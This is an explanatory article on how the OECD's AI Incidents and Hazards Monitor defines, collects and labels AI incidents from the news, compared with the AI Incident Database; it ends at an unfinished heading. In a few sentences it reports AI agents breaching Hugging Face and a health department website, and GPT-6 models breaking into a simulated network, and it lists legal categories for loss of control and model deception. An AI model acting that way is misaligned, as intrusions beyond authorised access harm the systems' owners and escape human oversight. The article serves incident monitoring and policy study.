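# The OECD AI Incidents Monitor: how it counts AI incidents from the news, and what the counts can show

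## What is the monitor, and what does the OECD count as an AI incident or hazard?

The AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor (AIM) is a public website that automatically collects news reports of harm, or possible harm, from artificial intelligence. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body of 38 mostly wealthy countries, runs the site. Event Registry, a commercial news-monitoring service, supplies articles from around the world, and language models pick out those that describe an AI incident or hazard and label them by country, industry and type of harm. Visitors can search the records and plot their number over time. The site opened in beta in 2023 as the AI Incidents Monitor, and the OECD later added "hazards" to the name.

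An expert group on AI incidents started the monitor and develops it with support from the Patrick J. McGovern Foundation, an American philanthropy, according to the OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*. The OECD set up the group in January 2023 to agree on definitions and a reporting format, and to build a monitor that would apply them to real cases. One of the group's four co-chairs came from the European Commission, whose proposal for an AI Act was then before the EU's legislators, and the wording of that law clearly influenced the OECD's definitions.

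When the OECD launched AIM, it gave two purposes for it. The first was to supply real-time evidence for policy and regulation, above all about which risks materialise and which types of AI system cause them. The second was to lay the groundwork for a common reporting framework, because some countries might make incident reporting mandatory and others voluntary, and both would need a shared method. The second purpose requires only varied cases for testing definitions. The first is more demanding, because a regulator who ranks risks by AIM's records has to know how well those records represent the harm that occurs. The OECD described incidents in the media as "only the tip of the iceberg".

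In September 2026 the OECD still labelled AIM a beta version and an "automated media discourse monitor", and warned readers not to report its contents as the official views of the organisation or its member countries. On the methodology page, the OECD adds that it does not independently verify the accuracy or completeness of the news reports, and that it does not endorse the articles it includes. A record in AIM therefore shows that news outlets reported something that software then classified as an incident or hazard. It does not mean the OECD has found that the harm took place or that AI caused it.

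### From a working definition to five terms

When the expert group began its work, aviation, nuclear safety, medicine and cybersecurity each had their own terms for things going wrong. The OECD's *Stocktaking for the development of an AI incident definition* (October 2023) compared them. "Accident" often means something more serious than "incident". It also suggests that the harm was unintended, which would be misleading for a malicious deepfake, while "incident" covers both intended and unintended harm.

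The stocktaking paper gave an early working definition of an AI incident as an event in which the development or use of an AI system caused harm to people, property or the environment, or infringed human rights such as privacy and non-discrimination. One draft had the word "allegedly" in square brackets before "caused", but the final definition omits it. The omission matters for a monitor based on news because much reporting on AI harm concerns accusations and lawsuits that no court has yet decided.

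The experts also tried a separate category for the "near miss", an event in which an AI system almost caused harm and only circumstance, not a safety measure, prevented it. They later classified near misses as hazards because they found no objective way to tell when a hazard had come close enough to harm to count as a near miss.

Karine Perset and Luis Aranda of the OECD set out the definitions that AIM now uses in the OECD's *Defining AI incidents and related terms*, published in May 2024. An AI incident is an event, circumstance or series of events in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system, or of several together, "directly or indirectly leads to" at least one of four harms:

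- injury to people or harm to their health;
- disruption of the management and operation of critical infrastructure;
- violations of human rights, or breaches of laws that protect fundamental, labour and intellectual property rights;
- harm to property, communities or the environment.

The clarifications attached to the list broaden it considerably. Health includes mental health. Hate speech, disinformation and damage to a person's reputation fall under rights, while financial loss and damage to a company's reputation count as harm to property. Interference with an election may count as disruption of infrastructure or harm to communities, depending on the country. Deliberate misuse counts even if the AI system does not malfunction. For example, the OECD's *From deepfake scams to biased AI* describes how fraudsters used AI-generated images and videos, presumably from a generator that worked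 as designed, to persuade a woman that she was in touch with Brad Pitt. She gave them 830,000 euros. Training a model on proprietary material can also count if it infringes copyright, even if the model is not yet on the market.

An AI hazard is an event, circumstance or series of events that "could plausibly lead to" an AI incident. The 2024 paper adds three more serious categories. A driver-assistance system that sometimes fails to recognise stopped vehicles can fall under each of the five categories in turn.

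| Term | The OECD's test | The driver-assistance fault |
|---|---|---|
| AI hazard | One of the four harms could plausibly follow | The car does not brake for a stopped lorry, but the driver does |
| Serious AI hazard | Death, serious harm of another listed kind, or a disaster could plausibly follow | The manufacturer learns that the fault recurs at motorway speed |
| AI incident | One of the four harms has occurred | A slow collision leaves a passenger with whiplash |
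| Serious AI incident | Death, or serious harm of another listed kind, has occurred | A fast collision kills a passenger |
| AI disaster | A serious incident disrupts a community or society and may test or exceed its capacity to cope | A faulty update reaches a whole fleet, and simultaneous crashes overwhelm a city's hospitals |

Every disaster is a serious incident, and every serious incident is an incident. Serious hazards are likewise a subset of hazards. For cars, the two hazard rows cover almost the same faults, since nearly any braking fault that could injure someone could also kill.

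The near miss, the whiplash and the death in the example could be counted as three events with one cause or as a single "series of events". Perset and Aranda chose that phrase partly so that several small incidents could together amount to a serious one. The phrase doesn't specify what to count as one incident, so a monitor needs its own rules for grouping news stories.

### Where judgement enters

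The definitions set no numerical threshold for "indirectly leads to" or "could plausibly lead to". *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents* (Perset, Aranda and Rispal, 2025) lists six ways in which an AI system may be connected with an incident. Three are direct: the system is the main cause, contributes to the harm, or fails to act when it should have. The indirect ones are overreliance or intentional misuse, human error, and failure to comply with the law. Several can apply at once. Suppose that in the fatal collision the system failed, but the driver was also looking at a phone and had ignored two warnings to watch the road. The crash would then qualify under more than one heading. The list sets no minimum share of responsibility for the AI system, so a fatal crash in which driver assistance played a trivial part could qualify too.

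"Plausibly" is even harder to interpret. The 2024 paper counts AI-related risks as hazards to the extent that they could lead to incidents, which might include a recall notice, a security researcher's demonstration or a credible warning about a product not yet on sale. A probability threshold would narrow this, but nobody can give the probability for many newer risks. Catherine Régis, Lee Tiedrich and Sarah Bérubé explain why in the OECD blog post *How can policymakers manage AI risks under uncertainty?* (December 2026): historical evidence is thin, models change quickly, and their behaviour in controlled tests does not always predict their behaviour in use.

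The OECD left the thresholds out partly because, as the stocktaking paper warned, terms for severity risk being vague without numbers and arbitrary with them. A limit in US dollars, for example, would mean different things in different countries. Participants in the OECD's workshops also doubted that a short, agreed definition of "harm" was practical, and suggested a process for judging case by case. The 2024 paper therefore lets each jurisdiction decide what counts as serious. This is sensible in a template for national laws, but it is a problem for statistics, because two careful people can apply the same definition to the same news and get different totals. AIM uses language models to make these judgments.

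### The common reporting framework

In February 2025, the OECD published a framework that specifies what a report on an AI incident or hazard should contain. To build it, Perset and colleagues began with 88 criteria from four sources: the OECD's scheme for classifying AI systems, its portal on product recalls, AIM itself, and the AI Incident Database (AIID), a public collection of submitted reports that human editors review. They kept ten criteria that appeared in at least three of the four sources and added 19 to fill gaps, for a total of 29.

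Seven of these are mandatory:

- a title;
- a description of the incident;
- the AI system's relation to it;
- information about the person submitting the report;
- supporting material;
- severity;
- the type of harm.

The other 22 are optional, including the date, the country, the name and version of the AI system, and the organisation that developed or deployed it. A short mandatory list makes reporting easier, and Perset and colleagues allow national authorities to require more. But a report can meet the framework's minimum requirements and still omit when and where the harm happened and whose system was involved, which are needed to compare years, countries or companies. The breadth of the system's deployment, from a pilot project to widespread use, is also optional. It is the closest the framework comes to recording exposure, the amount of AI use in which a given harm could occur.

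Some of AIM's fields closely follow the framework. Its search filters for an AI system's task use the same eight named categories, from object detection to content generation, and its four levels of autonomy are identical. The lists of business functions differ by little more than a word. AIM splits the framework's "physical" harm type into death and injury, and adds women to the affected groups. The two are similar partly because AIM was one of the framework's sources.

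AIM's severity field matches the framework less closely. The framework offers the five terms from the 2024 paper, whereas Perset and colleagues described AIM's field in 2025 as mostly about physical harm, with the values hazard, injury and death. A ruinous fraud has no obvious place on that scale. The framework also requires submitters to declare their relation to the incident. AIM has no equivalent because it uses news articles, which have no submitter.

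The OECD has long planned to fill that gap. In its 2023 stocktaking paper, it promised an open submission process and said it expected court judgments and the decisions of supervisory authorities to supplement the news. In 2025 Perset and colleagues presented open submissions as the way to test the framework in practice. The methodology page still describes the submission process as "currently being developed" and lists court rulings and regulators' decisions among the "next steps". Until these sources are added, AIM depends on journalists to find out about an incident and consider it worth a story.

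### How legal reporting duties compare

No one is required to report to AIM. The EU, California and New York have passed laws that require companies to report, but those laws cover a much narrower range of events than AIM does.

The EU's AI Act is closest in wording. The responsible OECD committee approved the OECD definitions on 14 March 2024, one day after the European Parliament adopted the Act, and the OECD paper reproduces the Act's definition of a "serious incident" in an annex. Both definitions include harm that an AI system causes "directly or indirectly". The Act, however, covers only death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, serious harm to property or the environment, and any infringement of EU laws that protect fundamental rights. Its threshold for rights is lower than that of the OECD's own "serious AI incident", which requires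 a serious violation. The Act also leaves out hazards. The Commission's 2021 proposal included events that "might have led or might lead" to harm, but the text that Parliament adopted does not contain those words. The case of the lorry that the driver avoided would therefore be a hazard under the OECD definition but not a "serious incident" under the Act.

The duty falls on providers of high-risk AI systems, which must promptly notify national market surveillance authorities under Article 73, according to the law firm Latham & Watkins. In draft guidance on that article, the European Commission (2025) names AIM and the common reporting framework as the most notable of the other international reporting regimes, and seeks to align with the OECD framework "wherever possible". The draft was open for consultation until 7 November 2025.

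When the European Commission released the draft, it expected Article 73 to apply from August 2026. EUbusiness' *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence* (2026) reported that the Council gave final approval in June 2026 to amendments to the Act known as the digital omnibus. These delay some compliance requirements, according to ALFIE's *EU AI Act implementation*. The Commission had proposed that the requirements apply by December 2027 at the latest for high-risk uses listed in the Act, such as recruitment, and by August 2028 at the latest for AI built into regulated products. The reporting duty on high-risk systems may therefore not have applied from August 2026, although European and national authorities began enforcing the Act on 2 August, as EUbusiness' *EU starts to enforce AI Act rules and transparency requirements* (2026) noted.

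Article 55 of the EU AI Act sets a separate duty to report serious incidents for providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk, which are the most capable models of the kind used in chatbots. The European Commission published a reporting template for these providers on 4 November 2025, according to Digital Policy Alert. Act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* lists deadlines of two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, ten days for a death, and 15 days for serious harm to health or property.

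California's SB 53, in force since 1 January 2026, is narrower. It applies to developers of frontier models, the largest general-purpose models, and covers four kinds of "critical safety incident". Two count only if they result in death or bodily injury: tampering with or theft of a model's weights (its learned parameters), and loss of control over a model. The other two are harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised, and a model deceiving its developer in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. Developers have 15 days to report an incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services. New York's RAISE Act, which also applies to frontier developers, gives them 72 hours and is due to take effect on 1 January 2027.

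A 2026 case shows how much these thresholds differ from the OECD's. AI agents from OpenAI breached Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. California officials said the breach did not meet the state's threshold for mandatory reporting, while OpenAI did notify the EU authorities, according to *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a September 2026 GovAI policy brief by Zaheed Kara. Kara recommends extending mandatory reporting to near misses and to incidents during training, testing and internal use. The OECD's definitions already cover both, but AIM can record such events only once news outlets report them.

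## How does a news story become a record, and how reliable is the labelling?

AIM gets its news from Event Registry, which processes more than 150,000 articles a day and groups articles about the same event. Event Registry tags each news event with concepts such as "machine learning", "self-driving car" or "facial recognition", and AIM retrieves only the events with an AI-related tag, about 1,000 a day. If journalists blame a wrongly stopped benefit on a "computer error" and never mention AI, the event will probably not get an AI-related tag, and no later step can recover it.

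### From news event to record

Since November 2024, the OECD has used language models to classify these events as incidents, hazards or unrelated. The models begin with Event Registry's summary of each event. OpenAI's GPT-4o mini, a smaller and cheaper model than GPT-4o, discards events that seem unrelated, and GPT-4o classifies the rest again. This presumably saves money, but GPT-4o cannot recover events that GPT-4o mini wrongly discards.

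The same two-step process then classifies the individual articles, this time from their content, and the event takes the most common label among them. In the OECD's example, the models label an event as an incident from its summary but label two of its three articles as hazards, so the event becomes a hazard. If none of the articles qualifies as an incident or a hazard, the event is removed as unrelated. The OECD gives no rule for ties, which could easily arise when an event has only two articles. It also does not mention removing reprints, so a news agency's story that two papers run word for word may count twice.

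When a record enters AIM, another OpenAI model, o3-mini, writes its title and summary and fills in fields such as country, harm type, severity and affected groups. It works from three articles by different outlets, which AIM selects by each outlet's rank in its own country, so a leading paper in a small country can be chosen over a large international outlet. The published method includes no later update, so the summary may still attribute the harm to an AI system after an investigation has cleared it.

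### Grouping and the four-day window

Event Registry sometimes creates several news events for one happening, so AIM compares each new event with its existing records. It represents every summary as an embedding, a long list of numbers that a model produces in such a way that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. Cosine similarity treats two such lists, *a* and *b*, as arrows and measures the angle between them:

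cos θ = (a · b) / (|a| × |b|)

The result is 1 if the arrows point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. For the lists (3, 4) and (4, 3), the top of the fraction is 3 × 4 + 4 × 3 = 24. Each arrow has length 5, so the similarity is 24/(5 × 5), or 0.96. Real embeddings contain many more numbers, but the calculation is the same.

AIM finds the ten existing records with the closest summaries and uses o3-mini to decide whether the new event belongs with any of them. The model is needed because nearly identical summaries can describe different events, such as fake images of two different actresses. Summaries of the same event can also differ a lot, for example when one report on a data breach is about the hackers and another is about a minister's apology. The model cannot choose a match that is not among the ten.

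The pipeline runs daily on events that are one to four days old, and it adds new articles to a record for four days after the event. The OECD chose this window to capture the peak of media coverage. It warns that articles published later are "likely to be misclassified as a separate event", despite the grouping step.

Many AI harms stay in the news far longer than four days. A death, for example, can lead to a lawsuit, a trial and a settlement. In *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026) point out that articles about an incident often appear months or even years afterwards, and they conclude that the four-day window probably splits single incidents across several records. In *Whose Risks Count?*, Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues (2026) combined AIM with two hand-curated collections, the AIID and the AIAAIC Repository. Where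 they knew both dates, the date in the database came a median of 117 days after the harm began, and more than 485 days after it for a quarter of the incidents.

The OECD's *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* (AIM) often dates incidents by their news coverage rather than by when the harm happened. For example, an incident dated 10 November 2026 is about Australia's decision to create an AI regulator after an OpenAI agent breached a health department website in June. A chart of incidents by month would put the breach in November, and would count it twice if AIM had also recorded the first reports as an incident.

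### How many records a day?

The OECD's methodology page gives two figures for the number of incidents or hazards AIM identifies each day. The summary table lists around 10, from about 1,000 AI events, but a note below it gives an average of 30.

The totals on the site support the higher figure. AIM listed about 18,935 records on 12 November 2026 and 19,533 on 2 December, a net increase of 598 in 20 days, or 29.9 a day. The OECD added more new records than that if it also removed or merged old ones. Both the higher and the lower figure were already on the page in September 2025, and the lower one may be out of date.

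### The classifier before November 2024

AIM originally used a smaller language model that Event Registry trained for the task. *Event Registry data*, an OECD methodological note, says that software first identified the names of companies, products, people and places in a sentence. A classifier built on RoBERTa, a language model from 2019, then estimated the probability that the sentence described an AI incident involving a particular pair of those names. In one example, the sentence describes a Tesla Model S on Autopilot that failed to stop at a junction, hit a parked Chevrolet and killed a 22-year-old. The pairs include "Tesla" and "Autopilot", and "Autopilot" and the victim's name. A second model used the sentence and the next two to assign the severity, harm type and affected groups.

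Event Registry also used a broader definition of AI than the OECD's. It included any function that people think of, or once thought of, as requiring human intelligence. A simple statistical formula for credit scoring qualified, as did any other algorithm that took over part of a decision. Event Registry's definition of an incident covered "unexpected or unintended" events, including those in which a system only deviated from its expected performance, but the OECD's includes deliberate misuse and requires harm.

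This method had produced 12,883 records from 70,612 articles by the end of August 2024, according to Grobelnik, Massri and colleagues (2024), in *Pojavljanje incidentov ob uporabi Umetne Inteligence*. They helped to develop the monitor, and their demonstration of its search function inadvertently exposed an error. A search for Slovenia returned two records, one of which was about Microsoft's rising carbon emissions. That record was linked to Slovenia by a remark in one article that the company had used more electricity than the whole country. The researchers suggested that manual checks could be added in future.

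The OECD is relabelling the records from before November 2024 with the current method, work it described as under way in both September 2025 and December 2026. Mengesha and colleagues counted 14,530 records in spring 2026, only 1,647 more than the old method had produced some 20 months earlier. Even at ten a day, the new pipeline would have added more than 5,000 by then, so the OECD presumably deleted or merged several thousand old records during the relabelling.

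A rise or fall that spans November 2024 may therefore result from the new definition and models rather than from a change in the news. The figures for earlier years may also differ between downloads. Comparisons that start after November 2024 are safer, and a longer trend means little without its download date.

### Accuracy figures and the base-rate problem

The OECD's methodology pages give accuracy figures only for the old models. Event Registry trained the classifier on 766 examples of AI incidents and 996 "hard" negatives, which it chose because they resembled incidents. It then tested the classifier on another 245 incidents and 94 hard negatives. Of the items the classifier flagged, 89% were incidents (precision), and it flagged 90% of the true incidents (recall). The model that filled in the details did worse. It got severity right 76% of the time and harm type 57% of the time, and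 its precision and recall for affected groups were 69% and 66%. Because about four in ten harm types were wrong, the old records were a poor guide to which harms were most common.

Even the 89% is less impressive than it looks, because 72% of the test examples were incidents, so a program that flagged everything would have had 72% precision and perfect recall. The published scores imply that the classifier found about 220 of the 245 incidents and wrongly flagged about 27 of the 94 negatives, or nearly three in ten. Most unrelated stories in a day's news are easier to reject than these hard negatives, but there are far more of them.

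Suppose that 10 of the day's 1,000 AI-tagged events are real incidents or hazards, and that the system finds 9 of them. If it also wrongly flags 9 of the other 990, an error rate below 1%, it publishes 18 records and half of them are wrong. Small changes in the error rate have a large effect:

| False alarms among the 990 unrelated events | Records published | Share correct |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (0.1%) | 10 | 90% |
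| 9 (0.9%) | 18 | 50% |
| 20 (2%) | 29 | 31% |

The daily output in the last row is about the same as AIM's, but a nearly perfect system would also produce about that many records on a day with 30 real incidents and hazards. The number of records is therefore not evidence of their accuracy. To estimate precision, someone would have to check a random sample of published records by hand. To estimate recall, they would also have to check a sample of the discarded events.

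The OECD gives no such results for the GPT-4o pipeline on its methodology page. The abstract of *AI incidents analysis and trends* (2026), a talk by the monitor's team at the AAAI conference in January, covers the definitions, data collection and system architecture but gives no error rate. The abstract of *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media*, an OECD working paper that sorts AIM's records into 14 themes, doesn't give one either.

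The current pipeline may well be more accurate than the old one, since it reads whole articles and checks each event several times. If two checks each let through 10% of unrelated events and their errors were independent, only 1% would pass both. But GPT-4o mini and GPT-4o come from the same developer and apply the same definitions, so they probably make many of the same errors, especially about what is "plausible".

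Tests of other language models on similar tasks are encouraging. Mengesha and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model from Anthropic, whether incident records matched a specific question, and compared its answers with those of three or four human raters. They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for agreement no better than chance and 1 for perfect agreement. The average kappa between the model and the humans was 0.69 for injuries and damage involving autonomous vehicles, compared with 0.56 between the humans. For chatbots and self-harm, the figures were 0.81 and 0.68. The researchers call this a sanity check because there were so few raters. Allmendinger and colleagues compared the much newer Claude Opus 5.5 with a human coder on 100 incidents and found a kappa of 0.92.

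Neither test involved AIM's own models. Both used records from incident databases, so the models did not have to find a few relevant events among a thousand. The modest agreement between the human raters suggests that even a careful manual check of AIM would leave some labels in dispute.

Allmendinger and colleagues had a model screen AIM's reports again for their own study rather than rely on AIM's labels. The model was to drop reports in which no harm had occurred or AI had played no part. They instructed it to reject spyware, ordinary malware and generic IT failures unless AI involvement was stated in the summary. They do not report how many records failed for each reason, so their study gives no error rate for AIM either.

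### The records dated 1 December 2026

On 2 December 2026, the OECD's site listed 17 records dated the previous day, 11 labelled as incidents and six as hazards. One day's records can show how the labelling goes wrong, but they are too few and too arbitrarily chosen to give an error rate. Some are straightforward, such as the record of an Indiana state trooper who faces charges after using an AI licence-plate reader to track her ex-husband's car.

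AIM applies the hazard label much more loosely. One hazard is a plan by Nvidia and SpaceX to launch an AI data centre into orbit by 2027. The record mentions space debris, cooling problems and the financial risk of using unreachable hardware as collateral. Another is a forecast by Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, that advanced AI could wipe up to $500 trillion off global asset values. AIM's own summary describes the scenario as speculative. A third is a stress test by the rating agency Fitch, in which about 10% of nearly 3,500 companies could face pressure on their credit ratings. The phrase "could plausibly lead to" is vague enough to cover all three, but a total that includes a product announcement, a prediction and a financial exercise partly measures how much people talk about AI risk.

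The grouping step also seems to have wrongly split one event between two records and merged it with a different event in one of them. The first record describes how attackers used AI tools to breach Canadian government networks, affecting 4,600 people and organisations and compromising 125,000 documents. The second combines what appears to be the same breach with a British test in which OpenAI's GPT-6 models broke into a simulated company network. This combined record lists the United Kingdom as its country. Its explanation discusses only the test, and treats the intrusion as realised harm to property even though the network was simulated. A count of British incidents would therefore include a test that harmed nobody.

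Several of the incidents are composite narratives, which combine several cases into one article about a pattern. One covers the effects of data centres on farmland across the United States, and another covers a series of cyberattacks on American federal agencies, local governments and infrastructure. Mengesha and colleagues also noticed composite narratives in AIM, along with reports of potential vulnerabilities that are not discrete incidents.

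The model also separates incidents from hazards inconsistently. It labelled a fake photograph showing an Egyptian actress in poor health an incident because it caused public concern, but labelled AI-generated falsehoods about the Bangladeshi army circulating on social media a hazard because the article did not confirm any harm. When parents from eight US states sued Google over its Gemini tools in schools, the model labelled the event an incident on the basis of "realized harm (or at least alleged harm)". In an earlier record, from 9 November, the summary says that AI-assisted attacks in Hyderabad resulted in significant financial fraud, but the explanation classifies the event as a hazard on the grounds that no harm has occurred.

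Users can filter out the hazards, which made up 37% of the records that Mengesha and colleagues counted in spring 2026. This would remove the orbital data centre and the market forecast, but it would also remove the fraud in Hyderabad and leave both Canadian records in place. AIM also displays the model's reasoning with each record, so a reader can overrule a bad label. This works well for someone studying 50 records about one kind of harm, but nobody charting all 19,533 will read every explanation. The explanations are also AI-generated and may not accurately describe what led to the label.

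The explanations do show, however, that the published description of the method is incomplete. In many of them, the model rules out two categories, "Complementary Information" and "Beneficial Use", that are not among the three on the methodology page. Judging by how the model uses the terms, complementary information means updates on past incidents or responses to them, and beneficial use means AI that serves only to counter some external harm. An explanation on the site in April 2026 already mentioned complementary information.

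A separate category for follow-up stories makes sense because many of them fall outside the four-day window, but it misses some. The Australian record, for example, is still labelled "incident" because of the breach in June, even though the explanation describes the new regulator as complementary information. The OECD does not state when it introduced these categories or whether it has applied them to older records, so the series may have a second break at some unknown date after November 2024.

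## How does it differ from the AI Incident Database?

At the AI Incident Database (AIID), people decide whether a story describes an incident and whether that incident is already on file, decisions that AIM leaves to language models. The AIID is older than AIM. It opened to the public in 2020 as a project of the Partnership on AI, which is funded by technology companies that share its board with civil society groups.

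In *Preventing Repeated Real World AI Failures by Cataloging Incidents*, the AIID's founder, McGregor (2020), modeled the database on two older systems. One was the US database of aviation accidents, and the other was Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures, a list that gives each publicly disclosed software flaw a number so that everyone can refer to it in the same way. The AIID likewise numbers each incident and groups reports about it under that number. Incident 3, for example, joined 18 reports on the crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX 8. The AIID has no equivalent of aviation's crash investigators, so, like AIM, it relies mostly on what journalists publish.

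The Responsible AI Collaborative, founded for the purpose, now runs the database. McGregor is its executive director and Daniel Atherton its lead editor. The database lists only these two as current incident editors.

### From submission to incident number

Anyone can submit a report to the AIID through a web form. Most submissions are news articles, but the database also takes court filings, academic papers and social media posts. It had received 5,866 submissions by spring 2026, according to Mengesha, McGregor and colleagues.

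According to *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026), an editor then checks the report and searches for an existing record of the same event. If there is one, the editor adds the report to it, and does the same with any later lawsuit, recall or regulator's finding. Otherwise the editor creates a new incident number and writes a title and a description of about 500 characters, using words such as "reportedly" where the facts are in dispute. The editor dates the incident to the event or the first harm, and uses the publication date only as a last resort.

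An incident in the AIID must implicate an AI system in "alleged harm or near harm" to people, property or the environment. This definition keeps the word "alleged", which the OECD dropped, and includes near misses, which the OECD moved to hazards. A near miss qualifies if something outside the system prevented the harm. If a driver brakes for a lorry that the car failed to detect, the event is therefore probably an incident in the AIID and a hazard in AIM. If the car's own emergency brake stops the car instead, the AIID would usually not count the event.

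The AIID requires a stronger causal link between the AI system and the harm than the OECD does. Its editors exclude harms that would probably have happened in much the same way without the AI system. They would exclude a crash in which driver assistance played a trivial part, but the OECD could count it because its definition includes events where an AI system "indirectly leads to" harm.

The AIID puts possible harms that have not yet occurred in a separate category, "issues". *Indexing AI Risks with Incidents, Issues, and Variants* (McGregor, Paeth and Lam, 2022) explains that the editors needed the category because reports that failed the incident test had piled up in the review queue. Issues resemble the OECD's hazards, and the editors said in 2024 that they would harmonise the two, but the October 2026 guide still uses the term "issues". The guide also normally excludes forecasts and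 failures that stay inside a test, so neither the prediction of a $500 trillion fall in asset values nor the break-in to a simulated British network would normally become an AIID incident.

### Why AIM has ten times as many records

| | AIM | AIID |
|---|---|---|
| Total in spring 2026 | 9,218 incidents and 5,312 hazards | 1,460 incidents |
| Sources | News articles from Event Registry | Submissions, mostly news articles |
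| Languages | News from around the world, with a bias towards English | Mostly English, plus editors' searches in other languages |
| One record | Articles that software groups together | An event or campaign that an editor defines |
| Duplicates | Common | Rarer, because editors search for an existing record first |
| Usual delay | Days | Weeks to years |
| New records per day | About 30 (November 2026) | About 1.6 (May to July 2026) |
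| Download | Up to 100 results at a time | The whole database |

In spring 2026, AIM had 14,530 records, almost exactly ten times the AIID's total. Without hazards, the ratio falls to about six. Some of the remaining AIM records are duplicates, because an article that appears after the four-day window can start a new record for the same event. When Mengesha and colleagues searched both databases for cases of chatbots and self-harm, they found many more duplicates and composite narratives in AIM than in the AIID.

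The two totals are also counts of different things. One AIID record covers Discord's automated moderation system, which reportedly banned more than 8,000 users by mistake. Two other records cover separate Florida scams in which fraudsters used AI-generated images of a missing dog to ask its owners for a vet's fee. The scams therefore add twice as much to the AIID's total as the bans do.

Some of the gap reflects wider coverage. AIM takes in every AI-tagged event that Event Registry finds, while a story enters the AIID only if someone submits it and an editor has time to process it. To measure how much more harm AIM captures, someone would have to go beyond the totals, match the two collections record by record, and check the AIM records that had no counterpart.

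The difference in speed is clearer. AIM processes events within four days, while the AI Incident Database can take years to add them. In September 2026, it added the case of a Kansas police lieutenant who used licence-plate readers to monitor his estranged wife, which a local television station had reported in October 2022.

Downloads let others check a result. A researcher can cite a dated snapshot of the AIID, and anyone can run the same analysis on it. AIM had a limited batch download in August 2024, but by spring 2026 Mengesha and colleagues had to split their search by date and combine the results. The OECD has also been relabelling old records, so others may be unable to repeat a study of AIM unless its author kept a copy of the data.

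### How editors shape the count

Human review does not make the AIID's totals a better measure of how often AI causes harm. In *AI Incident Roundup*, Atherton (2026) described how he came to add a cluster of cases from Kosovo. Reports of AI-generated and manipulated media around the country's election led him to read the local coverage and look back through earlier cases that the foreign press had mostly missed.

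Judging by their titles, at least 15 of the 148 incidents added between May and July 2026 concern Kosovo, which has fewer than two million people. They include 14 of the 25 incidents that Atherton grouped under political influence. He warned readers not to treat such clusters as a measure of how often harm occurred. The search was still useful because it preserved cases that an international news feed could easily miss.

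Searches like this also change the figures for past years. According to the *AI Incident Roundup* published in May 2026, Atherton searched Balkan news and fact-checking sites early that year and added a fake video of the Croatian footballer Luka Modrić from 2023. The AIID dates incidents by when they happened, so the addition raised its total for 2023.

The database's leaderboard credits Atherton with 902 new incidents, more than half of the total. If he stopped contributing for a while, the number of new incidents the database records would probably fall.

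*From Incidents to Insights* (Richards, Benn and Zilka, 2025), an outside study, reached similar conclusions after analysing all 962 incidents and 4,743 reports that the AIID held in March 2025. It concluded that the collection was neither complete nor representative. Journalists favour surprising or controversial events, contributors submit only a small fraction of what journalists publish, and almost all of the reports were in English. The number of reports per incident was also a poor guide to public interest, which McGregor had originally hoped it would indicate. One prolific contributor said they stopped looking for articles when new ones added nothing interesting or when time ran out.

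Richards and colleagues also checked the 163 reports that editors had tagged as official responses from the developers or deployers of the AI systems, and found that 97% did not meet the database's own definition. Many described the reactions of victims, legislators or other people who were not responsible for the system. The 2026 guide has a broader definition that includes action by courts, regulators and harmed parties, so many of those tags might now be correct. Counts of responses from before and after this change are therefore not directly comparable, and the same is true of AIM counts from before and after November 2024.

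### Deciding what is one incident

In *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database*, the AIID's editors describe cases they found difficult (Paeth, Atherton and colleagues, 2024). One is the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which the authorities wrongly accused families of fraud, partly because of a discriminatory algorithm. It is unclear when the algorithm began to affect decisions. It is also hard to say when the harm ended, because many children went into foster care. The AIID gives the whole scandal one incident number, but an editor could defend giving each family its own.

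Repeated failures cause a similar difficulty. The AIID lists many Tesla crashes as separate incidents, but it recorded a US regulator's investigation, opened after more than a dozen fatal accidents, as one incident. Reports on such investigations often lack the details needed to tell one crash from another. The editors created a category called "variants" for close repeats of a known incident. A variant must involve the same system and have similar causes and harms.

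Other harms have no identifiable victim. YouTube's recommendation algorithm allegedly showed more videos about election fraud to people who already doubted the result of the 2020 US election. Paeth and colleagues were unsure whether any individual viewer had been harmed, but they included the case because of the possible harm to society.

Disinformation campaigns contain many small events, and the 2026 guide lets AIID editors record both a campaign and a notable event within it. The guide therefore intentionally allows one deepfake to contribute to two incidents. AIM leaves the same choices to a language model, whereas AIID editors can explain a difficult decision in a note, and a researcher who disagrees can regroup the reports.

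### A test on labour policy

In *Does artificial intelligence harm labour?* (2025), Ledford, a doctoral student at the University of Illinois, tested whether policymakers could use either database to learn how AI affects workers. Ledford collected data from both on 1 August 2024.

Ledford found 600 AIM records from the United States since January 2023 that listed workers as an affected group, based on 6,744 news reports. AIM marked 35% of them as future threats, compared with 25% of records in the whole database. Among the worker records in arts, entertainment and recreation, the share was 70%. Hollywood's strikes over AI received heavy coverage at the time, and Ledford warned that reliance on news could make such industries look more affected than they were.

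The AIID had no filter for workers, so Ledford downloaded all 721 incidents and searched their reports for seven terms, such as "hiring", "scheduling" and "worker death". He found about 126 candidates and selected 57 of them by hand. All six incidents that matched "scheduling" were about labour, but only 11 of the 33 that matched "compensation" were, because the word also appears in stories about payments to consumers.

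The figures of 600 and 57 do not compare coverage fairly. Ledford limited the AIM search to one country and 19 months, but searched the whole AIID. He also excluded speculative harms from the AIID set but not from the AIM set. Without the future threats, AIM's 600 would fall to about 390.

Ledford concluded that the two trackers did not show labour risks with enough detail and reliability to support comprehensive policy. AIM's only relevant label, "workers", covered both people whose jobs AI might replace and people who build AI systems. In the AIID, labour was often a minor theme in reports about other subjects, so finding the relevant cases took a lot of judgement.

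The study tested AIM's old pipeline, which the OECD replaced three months later. If the old model's 69% precision for affected groups held for workers, about 186 of the 600 records were wrongly labeled as affecting workers. The current models may be more accurate, but they cannot separate warehouse staff from software engineers if both belong under the same label.

### What each design does best

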